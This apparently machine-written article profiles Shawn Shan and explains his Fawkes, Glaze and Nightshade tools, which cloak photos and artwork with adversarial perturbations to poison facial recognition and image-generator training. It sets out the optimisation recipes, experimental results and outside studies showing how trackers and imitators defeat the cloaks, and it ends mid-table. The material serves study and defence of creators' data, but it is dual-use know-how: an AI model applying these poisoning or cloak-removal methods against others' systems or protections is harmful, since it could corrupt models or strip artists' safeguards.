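# Shawn Shan and his work on Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade

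## Shan's career and the idea behind his three tools

Shawn Shan is a computer scientist who builds software that people can use to interfere with AI models trained on their pictures. He is an assistant professor at Dartmouth College. Before that he spent about eight years in one laboratory at the University of Chicago, first as an undergraduate and then as a doctoral student. He is best known for three programs. Fawkes (2020) hides faces from facial recognition, Glaze (2023) protects an artist's style from imitation, and Nightshade (2023–24) corrupts image generators that train on pictures without permission. The user runs a picture through one of these programs before posting it online. The altered picture looks much the same to people, but a model that trains on it learns something false.

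Security researchers call this data poisoning, which means changing training data so that a model trained on it behaves wrongly. They have mostly studied it as a threat to models, but Shan uses it to defend the people whose data the models learn from.

### From undergraduate to professor

In 2017 Shan heard a lecture by Ben Zhao, who had just moved to Chicago from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and emailed to ask whether they could work together. Zhao runs the SAND Lab (Security, Algorithms, Networking and Data) with his wife, Heather Zheng. Labs like theirs rarely take undergraduate researchers, but Zhao was new and short of people. Shan told Chicago magazine (*The Great AI Art Heist*, 2025) that he then "all but stopped going to classes" and stayed in the lab.

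Shan earned his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees at the University of Chicago. According to the university, Fawkes dates from his last undergraduate year. He also spent two summers at Meta as a software engineer, according to his student biography there. In his dissertation, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*, Shan (2025) recalls starting graduate school in 2020 as an enthusiast who expected AI to help medicine, education and robotics. He writes that the picture darkened in 2022, when image and text generators came close to human performance. Fawkes was already a reaction to companies scraping faces from the web, so his change of mind seems to have been about generative AI in particular.

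The lab turned to protecting art after hearing from Kim Van Deun, a Belgian fantasy illustrator who had found Fawkes while looking for a way to protect photographs of herself. In 2022 she wrote to ask if it would work on her paintings. It would not, but she also told the researchers about an online town hall that the Concept Art Association was holding on generative AI, and Shan put it on Zhao's calendar. At the meeting, the painter Greg Rutkowski described searching for his own name and finding imitations. Karla Ortiz, the artist who hosted, said she would love a tool that produced bananas whenever someone typed her name into a generator. Glaze came out in March 2023, four months after the town hall, according to Chicago magazine.

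Shan completed the dissertation in August 2025 under the name Sixiong Shan. He most likely started at Dartmouth in 2026. His faculty profile, Dartmouth's *Shawn Shan*, has no start date, but he was not among the 30 professors Dartmouth (2025) introduced as having joined its faculty in 2025.

### Who did what

The papers on the three tools each have several authors, though press accounts tend to present the tools as Shan's work alone, and his dissertation says "I developed" of all three, as is usual in dissertations. Shan and Emily Wenger led Fawkes together. The author note in *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) lists them as co-first authors with equal contribution. The University of Chicago's announcement at the time, *UChicago CS Researchers Create New Protection Against Facial Recognition*, describes Wenger, then a third-year doctoral student, as co-leader with Shan, then in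 his first year. The other authors were Jiayun Zhang, Huiying Li, Zheng and Zhao.

Shan has a stronger claim to Glaze. MIT Technology Review's *Shawn Shan* (2024) credits him with coding its algorithm. According to the University of Chicago's *Three UChicago PhD Students from the Department of Computer Science*, Shan was student lead and led the algorithm design, the evaluation and the software, Jenna Cryan led the user studies, and Wenger gave general support. Rana Hanocka, an assistant professor, was also an author, along with the two heads of the lab. More than a thousand artists gave input, and Ortiz provided her entire catalogue for testing. The user studies were important because Glaze's success depends partly on whether artists will accept what it does to their pictures.

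Much of Shan's other work does the opposite and protects models from attackers. CSAuthors' bibliography *Shawn Shan* lists at least 27 papers from 2018 to 2025. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2020), he and his colleagues hide weaknesses in a model so that an attacker who exploits one reveals the attack. *Poison Forensics* (2022) is about tracing a data poisoning attack to its source, and *Post-breach Recovery* (2022) is about protecting a model after someone has leaked it. So when Shan turned to poisoning as a defence, he knew how a model's owner would try to stop it.

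### Awards, interviews and plans

Glaze brought most of the recognition. According to The Glaze Project, the paper won a Distinguished Paper Award and the 2023 Internet Defense Prize at the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference. In November 2023, Forbes named Shan, Wenger and Cryan to its 30 Under 30 list for 2024. It had approached them because of Glaze and placed them under consumer technology, its category for products that improve everyday life.

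In September 2024 MIT Technology Review named Shan, then 26, one of its 35 Innovators Under 35, for building tools that help artists protect their copyright. The Polsky Center's *UChicago Researchers Honored with Prestigious Innovation Awards* quotes the magazine's description of the yearly list as honouring "ingenious and elegant work that matters to the world at large". The magazine also made him Innovator of the Year, an award it had created the year before for one person on the list. The Glaze Project's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* links to the magazine's profile of him, dated 10 September. Zheng and Zhao had been on the list in 2005 and 2006.

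By then Shan often spoke in public. He explained the project on the Utah radio station KPCW (*Protecting human art from AI*, 2024), and that autumn he gave a keynote at Medientage München, a German media conference. He has mostly described his choice of research as a duty. He told the University of Chicago that it is hard to take a critical view of AI when most of the people and money in technology are going into building it, and that he feels obligated to continue. When Chicago magazine asked whether opposing large companies might hurt his career, he said that with so much at stake "my personal risk is less important". Dartmouth later hired him. He had also taken a class in twentieth-century art history to understand what he was trying to protect.

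Shan told MIT Technology Review that he next wanted to build tools to help regulators audit AI models and enforce the law, and to make Glaze and Nightshade easier to apply to games, music and journalism. He sees an opening in regulation because regulators want technical advice from outside Meta, Microsoft and Google, and few experts can offer it. Another of his projects concerns licensing arrangements that would let data owners and model builders trade fairly. The auditing and licensing plans both depend on institutions, which is slightly at odds with the argument for his three tools, since that argument starts from the failure of institutions to act in time.

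### The case for protection without permission

In the first chapter of his dissertation, Shan considers whether opt-outs, the law, or a mathematical technique called differential privacy could protect people's data from unwanted training, and finds each inadequate. He concludes that people need protection that works whether or not the company building the model agrees to it.

Opt-outs are signals that a picture or a website is off limits. The most familiar is robots.txt, a file where a site's owner lists what automated crawlers should not fetch. Nothing forces a crawler to obey it. Shan writes in his abstract that AI companies "frequently" ignore such signals, and he cites a 2025 study by Taein Kim and colleagues, including Wenger, which found that scrapers respect robots.txt selectively. "Selectively" is more accurate, since Shan himself notes elsewhere in the dissertation that larger companies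 have promised to comply, while smaller ones have no incentive to. He has shown that opt-outs are unreliable, which is enough for his purpose.

He thinks the deeper problem is how opting out works. A robots.txt file covers only one website, not the copies of a painting on other people's pages. Platforms often remove the metadata where an artist might record an objection. Artists would have to find every copy of every work and opt out each time, and by then a model may already have been trained on the work.

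Shan's own tools share some of these limits. They require the artist to process each picture before posting it, and they do nothing about unaltered copies already online or models already trained on those copies. The tools' advantage over robots.txt is that the alteration is in the picture itself, so the protection remains when a stranger copies the file to another site.

Differential privacy is a way of adding random noise to training so that no single item in the data has much influence on the result. Let *M* be the training procedure, and let *D* and *D′* be two training sets that differ in one item. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible trained models,

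P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

When ε is small, the model is nearly the same whether or not a given picture was in the data. Shan's main objection is that only the company can add the noise. Companies would have to choose to do it from the start and accept somewhat worse models, and he sees little sign that they will.

He also objects that the technique would not stop a model from learning a style, and he is right about the usual version, because its guarantee applies to each item separately. With ε = 0.1, one picture can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11 per cent. For an artist with *k* pictures in the data, the guarantee weakens to e^(kε), so the permitted factor for 200 pictures is e^20, or nearly 500 million, which is no protection. A company could make the guarantee meaningful by counting all of one artist's works as a single item, but it would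 need to know who made each work and would have to add a lot more noise.

Often someone other than the company does the copying. Style mimicry means further training an existing image generator on one artist's works so that it produces new images in that artist's style. Shan reports that this can require as few as 20 works and typically takes under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics processor. Someone copying an artist this way has no reason to add noise that would spoil the copy. This seems a stronger argument than the one about corporate reluctance, since it would hold even if every large company behaved well.

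Shan has a more favorable view of the law, which he thinks may be the most effective remedy in the long run. But he complains that it takes years, that it stops at national borders, and that plaintiffs struggle to prove what a model was trained on. The artists' own lawsuit has been slow. Ortiz and two other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and other companies in January 2023, and two and a half years later the two sides were still arguing over evidence. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendants' Request Regarding Disclosure to Dr. Zhao* (2025) settled a dispute about showing highly confidential material to the artists' expert, Shan's adviser Ben Zhao.

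Courts have moved faster elsewhere but have not given creators much certainty. In slides from July 2026, the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) summarises a 2025 ruling that the AI company Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes in Westlaw, a legal database, and could not rely on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. The appeal was still pending. Shan cites a 2025 decision in Meta's favour against a group of authors as a sign that courts are widening fair use to cover AI training. If judges decide that training on public pictures is lawful, waiting will not help the artists, and the question becomes whether they may still sabotage a use that the law allows.

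The point about borders is weaker. The artists are suing Stability AI, a British company, in California, and a business that wants American customers cannot easily ignore American courts, although anonymous hobbyists can.

Newer research supports Shan on proof. Gordon (2026), in *When AI art has no author*, describes work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which researchers often could not trace a generated image to particular training images. Removing individual images from the training set did not change what the model produced. This makes it harder for a plaintiff to link an output to a painting. It also makes opt-outs less useful, because an artist who removes one picture from a large dataset may see no difference in the model's output.

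Shan makes a good case that there is a gap, but that doesn't show that altered pictures can fill it. He is fairly frank about this, writing that his tools "are not foolproof" and that sophisticated adversaries can get around them. He claims that they raise the cost and risk of using data without consent.

### How a picture can mislead a model

All three tools exploit the way models represent pictures. A model's feature extractor turns a picture's pixels into a list of numbers, and the model compares pictures by these numbers rather than pixel by pixel. The list is the picture's position in feature space, where images that the model treats as alike lie close together. A facial recognition system attaches names to regions of this space. An image generator learns to turn a caption into numbers close to those of training pictures with similar captions, and a decoder then turns the numbers into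 pixels.

Distance in feature space does not match what people see. Two pictures that look identical to a person can lie far apart in it, if someone has computed the difference between them for that purpose. Such a small, computed change to the pixels is called a perturbation. Write Φ for the feature extractor, *x* for the original picture and *t* for a picture of something else. The basic recipe is to find the perturbation δ that

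minimises the distance between Φ(*x* + δ) and Φ(*t*), while keeping the visible size of δ below *p*.

The limit *p* is the perturbation budget. A larger budget lets the program push the picture further towards the target in feature space, but makes people more likely to notice the change. When the target is another person's face or another artistic style, Shan and his colleagues call the perturbation a cloak.

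An attacker can use a perturbation for evasion or for poisoning. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a picture so that a trained model gets it wrong. The model doesn't change, and it still gets unaltered pictures right. In a poisoning attack, the altered pictures go into the training data, which changes the model so that it makes mistakes on pictures nobody has altered. Shan's tools use poisoning, since a person can treat the photographs she posts but not the ones a street camera will take of her next year, and an artist can't control what a stranger asks a generator to draw.

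In a toy example, the extractor produces only two numbers. Photographs of robins land near (1, 1), sparrows near (2, 3) and crows near (9, 9). Someone perturbs a few hundred photographs of robins until they land near (9, 9) and posts them with the caption "robin". A model that trains on them learns to associate the word "robin" with the region around (9, 9). Shown an ordinary robin at (1, 1), a classifier may now answer "sparrow", because that is the closest label, while a generator asked for a robin may draw something black with a heavy beak. Real extractors produce far more than two numbers, and the training data will usually also contain ordinary robins, which weaken the effect of the poisoned pictures. The number of poisoned pictures needed to outweigh them has to be found by experiment.

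Shan's poison is also clean-label, meaning that a person would still think the label matches the image. Anyone checking the data would spot a photograph of a crow captioned "robin", and an automatic filter might too. In the example above, a checker sees a robin captioned "robin" and has no reason to remove it. Posting such a picture online and waiting is enough to get it into a training set, because image generators learn from billions of captioned pictures that their makers collect from the web with little filtering.

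The person posting a picture does not know which model will train on it, so she computes the perturbation on whatever feature extractor she has and hopes that it will work on others. This property, called transferability, varies a good deal from one pair of models to another. Once she has published the picture, the model's trainer can also try as many countermeasures as he likes, meaning any attempts to detect, remove or neutralise the perturbation.

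## Fawkes: hiding faces from facial recognition

Clearview AI, a private American company, collected more than three billion photos from social media and other websites without asking the people in them. It used the photos to build a system that can identify a stranger by their face, and police forces have used the system. Shan calls anyone who builds such a system without permission a tracker. A tracker could also be a government, or one person with a moderately powerful computer.

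Many trackers buy or license a feature extractor instead of training their own. They run labelled photos through it and store each person's position in feature space with their name. To identify someone in a new photo, they look for the closest stored position. *SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021) sorts about 30 tools against facial recognition by the step they attack, and places Fawkes among those that corrupt the stored records.

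Fawkes assumes that the tracker wants to recognise many people and has no special interest in the user, since anyone who wants to find one person can hire a private investigator. It also assumes that the user cloaks most of the online photos of herself and that the tracker can't access the originals, so Fawkes can't protect her from Facebook itself.

### Computing a cloak

Fawkes first chooses a target person. It draws random candidates from a public collection of faces, averages the positions of each candidate's photos in feature space, and picks the candidate whose average is farthest from the user's photos. Shan's example has Gwyneth Paltrow as the user and Patrick Dempsey as the target. The target only sets the direction in which Fawkes shifts the user's photos in feature space, so the tracker's system doesn't have to include the target. Shifting towards a real face also keeps the cloaked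 photos from ending up at a position so extreme that the tracker would notice.

Fawkes then pairs each of the user's photos with a random photo of the target and looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

Dist(Φ(*x* + δ), Φ(*t*)) + λ · max(|δ| − *p*, 0).

As before, Φ is the feature extractor; *x* is now the user's photo and *t* the target's. Dist is the straight-line distance between their positions. |δ| is the visible size of the change, which Fawkes measures with DSSIM (structural dissimilarity), a score designed to match how people notice differences. The perturbation budget *p* is 0.007 in the main experiments. The second term is zero while the change stays within the budget and grows as the change exceeds it, and λ sets how heavily the excess counts. In the experiments, the program adjusted δ 1,000 times for each photo. Every photo gets a different cloak, which makes it harder for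 a tracker to find a common pattern and subtract it.

The user posts the cloaked photos, and the tracker scrapes them and associates her name with the target's region of feature space. A later, unaltered photo of her maps to her true position. The system has no record of her there, so it returns the person whose record is closest.

In an invented example, feature space has two dimensions, and the tracker matches each new photo to the person whose training photos have the nearest average position. Alice's real photos land at (1, 1), her cloaked ones at (7, 7), and Bob's photos at (2, 4). If the tracker has only cloaked photos of Alice, her average is (7, 7). A new, uncloaked photo of her at (1, 1) is 8.5 away from that average and 3.2 away from Bob's, so the tracker identifies her as Bob.

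If half of Alice's training photos are uncloaked, her average moves to (4, 4), which is 4.2 from the new photo, and the tracker still identifies her as Bob. With three quarters uncloaked, the average is (2.5, 2.5), only 2.1 away, and the tracker recognises her. The protection fails when about 63 per cent of the photos are uncloaked. A tracker that looked for the single closest training photo would need only one uncloaked photo, at (1, 1), to identify her.

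### What the experiments found

Shan and his colleagues measured protection as the share of a user's new, uncloaked photos that the tracker's model misidentified. They trained four feature extractors, using two large face datasets and two network designs, and tested cloaks on photos of public figures.

When the user and the tracker had the same extractor, protection was 100 per cent at the 0.007 budget. Protection depended on the tracker's model including other people it could confuse with the user. It was 68 per cent with only two people in the model and above 99 per cent with more than six.

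At first, cloaks made with one extractor worked poorly against a different one, shifting photos only slightly towards the target. The team fixed this with adversarial training, further training the user's extractor on perturbed pictures so that it reacted less to small changes. A cloak that can still shift a photo in such a robust extractor tends to shift it in others too. Protection then ranged from 95 to 100 per cent across all pairs of extractors, and was also 100 per cent when the tracker trained a model from scratch.

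The team also uploaded 50 photos of one co-author to three commercial facial recognition services, then tested the services with 32 uncloaked photos. When the uploaded photos had robust cloaks, none of the services recognized the co-author in any of the test photos.

| Service | No cloak | Ordinary cloak | Robust cloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
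| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

This is a striking result, but it comes from a single face.

Leaked photos weakened protection far more than in the invented example. Once more than 15 per cent of the tracker's photos of the user were uncloaked, protection fell below 39 per cent. Shan was more optimistic in UChicago News' *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software*, where he said that Fawkes keeps working as long as cloaked photos outnumber uncloaked ones, and advised people with many old photos online to post more cloaked ones. In his own experiment, however, most of the protection was gone even when cloaked photos outnumbered uncloaked ones by more than five to one.

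The team's remedy was a decoy, or "Sybil", account. The user opens a second account under another name and fills it with photos of someone else, or with generated faces, cloaked so that the feature extractor places them where it places her uncloaked photos. A new photo of her then falls among the decoy's photos and gets the decoy's name. This kept protection above 87 per cent while fewer than 31 per cent of her photos were uncloaked. If she didn't know which of the four extractors the tracker used and had to prepare for all of them, average protection was still above 65 per cent. This seems like a lot of work for someone who wants to share holiday pictures, and it works only if the tracker never connects the two accounts.

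Simple countermeasures did little to help the tracker. Blurring the photos reduced its accuracy on other people by up to 18 per cent and left protection above 98 per cent. Random noise also reduced accuracy without weakening the cloak. JPEG compression reduced protection, but it reduced the tracker's accuracy more. A much more robust extractor than the user's did help the tracker, lowering protection to 64 per cent. The user could restore protection to 100 per cent by raising the budget above 0.01, but this made the changes to the photos more visible.

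### Microsoft catches up

The team released Fawkes in July 2020, and people had downloaded it nearly 100,000 times by 3 August. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, tried cloaked photos on his company's app and said they did not interfere with it, according to Cape Towner's *This tool could protect your photos from facial recognition* (2020). This is weak evidence because Clearview may well have held uncloaked photos of the same person. Ton-That also said Clearview already had billions of photos and could use Fawkes to make its model better at reading altered photos. Ben Zhao replied in UChicago News that other people's photos were irrelevant, and that training on cloaked photos would corrupt Clearview's model because the company could not tell which ones were cloaked.

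The first clear failure came within months, when Janssen and Carton (2021) repeated the Microsoft test with version 0.3.1 in *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications*. They trained Azure on 70 cloaked photos of one of the two researchers and photos of 40 other people, then tested it on 31 new photos. Azure identified all 31 at every cloaking level. The strongest level only lowered its average confidence from 96.6 to 79.3 per cent, and it sometimes left blue spots on the face that looked like bruises.

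On 28 January 2021 the Fawkes team announced that Microsoft had changed Azure. The team said its experiments suggested that Microsoft had trained the service against the released version of Fawkes. Version 1.0 followed in April. According to Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023), it computed cloaks on newer extractors from the ArcFace family and chose among models at random to make the cloaks less predictable. But it could not strengthen the old cloaks on photos that people had already posted.

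### Why the tracker has the last move

That problem is central to the most serious criticism of Fawkes. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested versions 0.3 and 1.0 together with LowKey, a similar tool from another group. They used photos of 530 celebrities, cloaked all the training photos of one celebrity at a time, and averaged the results over 20 celebrities. Their tracker gave each new photo the name attached to the closest training photo. The tools worked fairly well against an older extractor called WebFace, with the tracker misidentifying protected users 55 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for unprotected people.

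They then let the tracker use the tools too. It ran Fawkes and LowKey on public photos of up to 265 other people and trained its extractor to place cloaked and uncloaked photos of the same person close together. After that, it recognised protected users as well as anyone else. This answers Zhao's point well, because the tracker can make its own cloaked examples with free software and does not need to know which of its scraped photos are cloaked.

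A tracker can detect cloaked photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector on photos of 25 people, and on 20 new people it caught 99.8 per cent of the photos cloaked at Fawkes's highest setting, with almost no false alarms. Shan's team had mainly considered detectors that look for odd patterns in feature space, which they could evade by stopping the optimisation early or choosing a less distant target. Those measures weren't designed for a detector that works from the picture itself. A tracker could use such a detector to throw out cloaked photos, or police could use it to pick out people who are trying to hide.

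The most damaging test simply used a different extractor, without any attempt to defeat Fawkes. Version 0.3 caused many errors only on WebFace, the extractor it had been built to fool. Version 1.0 caused 100 per cent errors on its own extractor and worked reasonably well against three other established ones, but it failed against MagFace, a newer facial recognition model, and against a version of OpenAI's image model CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before version 1.0.

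These results are hard to reconcile with the 95 to 100 per cent that Shan's team reported for transfer between extractors. The team tested only on extractors it had trained itself, from two datasets, which may explain part of the difference. The type of tracker matters too. Shan's team usually used a tracker that added a simple classifier on top of a fixed extractor. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that setup easier to fool, with at least 93 per cent errors, than the closest-photo method, with 73 to 77 per cent, which they consider more typical of large systems.

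Their general argument is that the user has to choose a cloak before she posts a photo, and can't change it once someone has copied the photo. The tracker chooses its model afterwards, and can choose again every year. If a new model defeats the cloaks of 2020, the tracker can train on her photos from 2020 and ignore everything she has posted since, however good her newer cloaks are. This works because a system that has learned a person's face at 20 can still recognise it at 30. When the researchers cloaked half of a user's photos with version 0.3 and half with version 1.0, the error rate on version 1.0's own extractor dropped from 100 to 6 per cent.

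Waiting only helps the tracker if later models resist old perturbations. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues checked this on object recognition, where many models with known release dates are available. They computed perturbations that cut the accuracy of a group of 2015 models from 93 per cent to zero, counting an answer as right if it was among the model's top five guesses. On the same perturbed pictures, a model from December 2015 scored 36 per cent and one from October 2020 scored 86 per cent, though neither had been designed to resist those particular perturbations.

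They conclude that there can be no arms race between cloaking and facial recognition, because a better cloak can't protect photos that have already been posted, and that people need legislation instead. They also worry that Fawkes gives a false sense of security to people who would otherwise have kept their photos offline. Even a perfect cloak would come too late for most users, since a tracker could use photos from before 2020.

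The experiments were limited to tidy, already labelled photos and to one person using a cloak at a time. But the researchers made things easier for Fawkes by cloaking all of the user's training photos, when a single uncloaked one was enough to weaken the protection badly. The argument about timing seems right and doesn't depend on these details.

Shan concedes in his dissertation that a later workaround could expose photos that people have already cloaked, and writes that he is "under no illusion" that Fawkes is future-proof. He calls it a first step. His broader defence of his tools, that they raise the cost of using data without consent, is weaker for Fawkes than it might appear, since a tracker who switched to MagFace for its accuracy would have defeated the cloaks at no extra cost. Fawkes could protect people for a limited time against trackers with older models, which may still have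 been worth something to a person who had to post photos anyway.

The team last updated Fawkes in May 2022, by which time people had downloaded it more than 840,000 times, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026). It was still available in early 2026. Researchers still compare their own work with it, as *AuraMask* (2026) does with its photo filters. However, *FairDeFace* (2025) found that Fawkes's success rate against ArcFace was several tens of percentage points lower than earlier reports, possibly because some versions of ArcFace are newer than Fawkes 1.0.

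*Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) looks at a different danger, in which someone steals the stored feature-space positions and rebuilds faces from them. The researchers cloaked celebrity photos at Fawkes's middle setting and reconstructed the faces from the resulting positions. MobileFace, a small recognition model of the kind that runs on phones, still often matched the rebuilt faces to the real people.

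## Glaze: protecting an artist's style

By 2022, anyone could ask an image generator for a painting in the style of Greg Rutkowski and get a fair imitation, because its training data contained many of his pictures with his name in the caption. To copy a less famous artist, an imitator has to fine-tune (further train) the generator on that artist's pictures. The imitator includes the artist's name in each caption, and the generator learns to associate the name with the region of feature space where the pictures lie.

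In late 2022 Hollie Mengert, an illustrator in Los Angeles, found that someone had done this with her work. For *Invasive Diffusion*, Baio (2022) interviewed her and the person responsible, Ogbogu Kalu, an engineering student in Canada. Kalu had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, on 32 of her illustrations. The training took about two and a half hours on a rented graphics processor and cost less than $2. He released the model for anyone to use, with her name as part of the prompt.

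Mengert found this invasive. She said she would have refused permission, and that she couldn't have given it for many of the pictures because clients such as Disney owned them. She also thought the imitations were poor. The model had picked up her colours and brush textures, but she didn't see herself in the characters. Kalu took her name off the model when he heard how she felt, and two days later released another trained on 40 pictures by the comic artist James Daly III.

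### What the artists said

Mengert's reaction shows how much an imitation's success depends on who judges it. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) decided in *Glaze* that professional artists were the only reliable judges. Karla Ortiz and others told the team what changes to their pictures they could accept, and shared the team's first survey with groups such as the Concept Art Association and the Animation Guild.

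The survey drew 1,207 responses, 1,156 of them from artists. Respondents gave their views on AI art, said whether they would post cloaked pictures, and judged how well Glaze had disrupted some sample imitations. Then 151 volunteers took a longer survey about harder cases.

Ninety-seven per cent of the artists expected AI mimicry to reduce job security for some of their colleagues, and 88 per cent thought it would discourage students from studying art. After comparing work by 23 artists with imitations made without Glaze, 77 per cent called the mimicry successful or very successful. Several could spot differences but doubted that the public would. More than 95 per cent posted their work online, and 53 per cent of those had removed some of it or expected to. Many objected more to companies taking their pictures without permission or payment than to AI art itself.

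The team found its participants through artists who were already campaigning on the issue, so these figures probably overstate how worried artists in general were. The same people then judged whether Glaze worked, and over 88 per cent said they would like to use it.

### A cloak for style alone

Fawkes didn't work on paintings because image generators use different features from facial recognition models. A recognition model only has to tell people apart, so its features mostly describe identity. A generator has to rebuild whole pictures, so its features also describe the objects, their positions and the colours. A cloak that pulled a painting towards an unrelated picture would use most of its allowed perturbation to change content rather than style. When the team tried Fawkes and LowKey on art, both gave poor protection even with highly visible cloaks.

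Glaze therefore has to change the style without changing the content, although nobody has a mathematical definition of style. Impressionism, for instance, may depend more on colour and Cubism more on shape. The team used style transfer, an existing technique that redraws a picture in another style while keeping its subject and composition. The original and the redrawn copy then differ mostly in style.

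Glaze first picks a target style. It averages the feature-space positions of the artist's pictures, does the same for a few pictures in each candidate style, and ranks the candidates by their distance from the artist's average. The experiments used 1,119 candidates from WikiArt, a large collection of labelled artworks. Glaze chooses at random among those between the 50th and 75th percentiles of distance. A closer style might make no visible difference to an imitation. Artists get the best protection by using the same target for all their work.

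Next, Glaze uses Stable Diffusion to make a copy of the artwork in the target style. The artist never posts this copy. It only serves as a target for the last step, in which Glaze looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖Φ(*x* + δ) − Φ(Ω(*x*, *T*))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − *p*, 0).

Here *x* is the artwork, *T* the target style and Ω(*x*, *T*) the redrawn copy. The first term is the squared distance in feature space between the cloaked artwork and the copy. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) estimates how different two pictures look to a person. The second term penalises changes beyond the budget *p*, as in the Fawkes formula, with α in place of λ. The main difference from Fawkes is that Glaze's target is a version of the same picture. In the experiments, Glaze adjusted δ 500 times per artwork, which took 1.2 minutes on a good graphics processor and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary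 computer's main processor (CPU).

Suppose Ortiz paints a realistic portrait and Glaze picks "oil painting by Van Gogh", one of the targets in the paper. In an invented feature space with one number for content and one for style, the portrait is at (4, 1) and its Van Gogh copy is at (4, 9). If the budget allows a shift of 5 units, the cloaked portrait moves to (4, 6). If Glaze had instead aimed at one of Van Gogh's own landscapes, at (10, 9), the same shift would have moved the portrait to (7, 5), changing the style less and also changing the content.

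An imitator now fine-tunes a generator on this portrait and other cloaked works, with captions like "a woman at a window by Karla Ortiz". The captions still match what the pictures show, so the generator learns to associate her name with a style of about 6. When the imitator asks for a castle by Karla Ortiz, the generator draws one in a style between hers and Van Gogh's. Shan and his colleagues argue that even a partial shift can ruin an imitation, because thick brushstrokes look wrong in a realistic portrait. Real feature spaces don't separate content from style as neatly as this example does, so a real cloak is never this precise.

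### What Shan's team measured

The researchers tested Glaze on the work of four current artists, who each lent 26 to 34 private pictures, and of 195 historical artists. They fine-tuned an image generator on 80 per cent of each artist's pictures, then used the captions of the rest as prompts for new pictures.

Artists from the surveys judged the results for 13 of these artists. They compared four imitations with four originals and rated the protection on a five-point scale, and the team counted the share who chose "successful" or "very successful". The second measure was automatic and used the image model CLIP to classify each imitation by genre. The team counted a genre shift when the artist's real genre was not among the top three predictions.

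| Perturbation budget | Artist-rated protection | CLIP-based genre shift |
|---|---|---|
| No cloak | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 98.2% |
| 0.2 | 96.1% | 98.5% |

The team chose a budget of 0.05 because larger budgets added little and more than 92 per cent of artists were willing to post work cloaked at that level. Almost a third would have accepted 0.2, where anyone can see the changes. Many said they already posted low-resolution or watermarked pictures.

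The artists also counted protection as successful when an imitation was simply poor in quality. That makes sense for people worried about losing customers, but an imitator who improved the image quality could undo much of the measured protection.

Protection was still 91.3 per cent when the imitator's feature extractor had a different design from the artist's, and 90.2 per cent when it also had different training data. It was 87.2 per cent when only a quarter of an artist's pictures were cloaked. Fawkes did far worse when a few photos were left uncloaked. Shan and his co-authors say this is because a recognition system either gets the name right or doesn't, whereas a generator's output changes gradually, so every cloaked picture has some effect. They concede that an imitator could still copy an established artist using only old, uncloaked work.

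The team also uploaded cloaked pictures by 23 artists to scenario.gg, a commercial service that trains a model on a customer's images using a method the researchers did not know. Artists rated the protection at about 92 per cent, compared with 6 to 7 per cent for uncloaked pictures.

None of the countermeasures the team tried brought protection below 85 per cent. In his dissertation, Shan reports 87.4 per cent protection against the heaviest JPEG compression and 85.3 per cent when the imitator also sharpened the finished imitations with software. The training method that had defeated Fawkes weakened the cloak but spoiled the pictures, and protection stayed above 88 per cent. A detector found fewer than 53 per cent of the cloaked works, and over a third of the pictures it flagged were false alarms. But it was trained only on an artist's originals, while the detector that caught nearly every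 Fawkes cloak was trained on cloaked examples.

### Release and early attacks

People had downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times by June 2023, three months after its release for Windows and Mac. Chicago Innovation's *UChicago SAND Lab* gives over 1.3 million downloads, probably as of around the end of that year, since the Glaze website lists a Chicago Innovation Award for 2023. Neither figure measures how many artists use Glaze regularly.

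Because many artists work on phones and tablets, the team opened WebGlaze in August 2023, a free service that does the computing on rented servers. Artists need an invitation, and anyone who doesn't use generative AI is eligible. The Glaze Project keeps the software's code closed to make attacks harder, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to check how well Glaze works.

Spawning reported in *We tested Glaze art cloaking* that it got past an early version of Glaze in less than an hour. Spawning runs an opt-out scheme for artists, so it had a rival approach to promote, but it also praised the project and shared its findings with the team. Later in 2023, another group published IMPRESS, a method for removing cloaks. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the IMPRESS code and reported several limitations, including that its evaluation relied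 on automatic scores and that the method had little effect for artists who weren't already famous.

### The Zurich study

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024), the most thorough outside test, answered both objections. It covered Glaze 1.1.1 at its strongest setting, along with two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, two of its four authors, had also worked on the critique of Fawkes.

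They chose five historical and five contemporary artists, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 pictures by each, and generated images for ten prompts. In each comparison, five people saw one image from a model trained on protected art and one from a model trained on the unprotected originals, and judged which had higher quality and which better matched the artist's style. The judges would choose the image from protected art half the time if protection made no difference, and never if it worked perfectly.

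| How the imitator used the Glazed art | Preferred for quality | Preferred for style |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on it directly | 22.2% | 30.8% |
| Cleaned it first by "noisy upscaling" | 39.4% | 41.6% |
| Best of four methods for each image | 56.6% | 51.2% |

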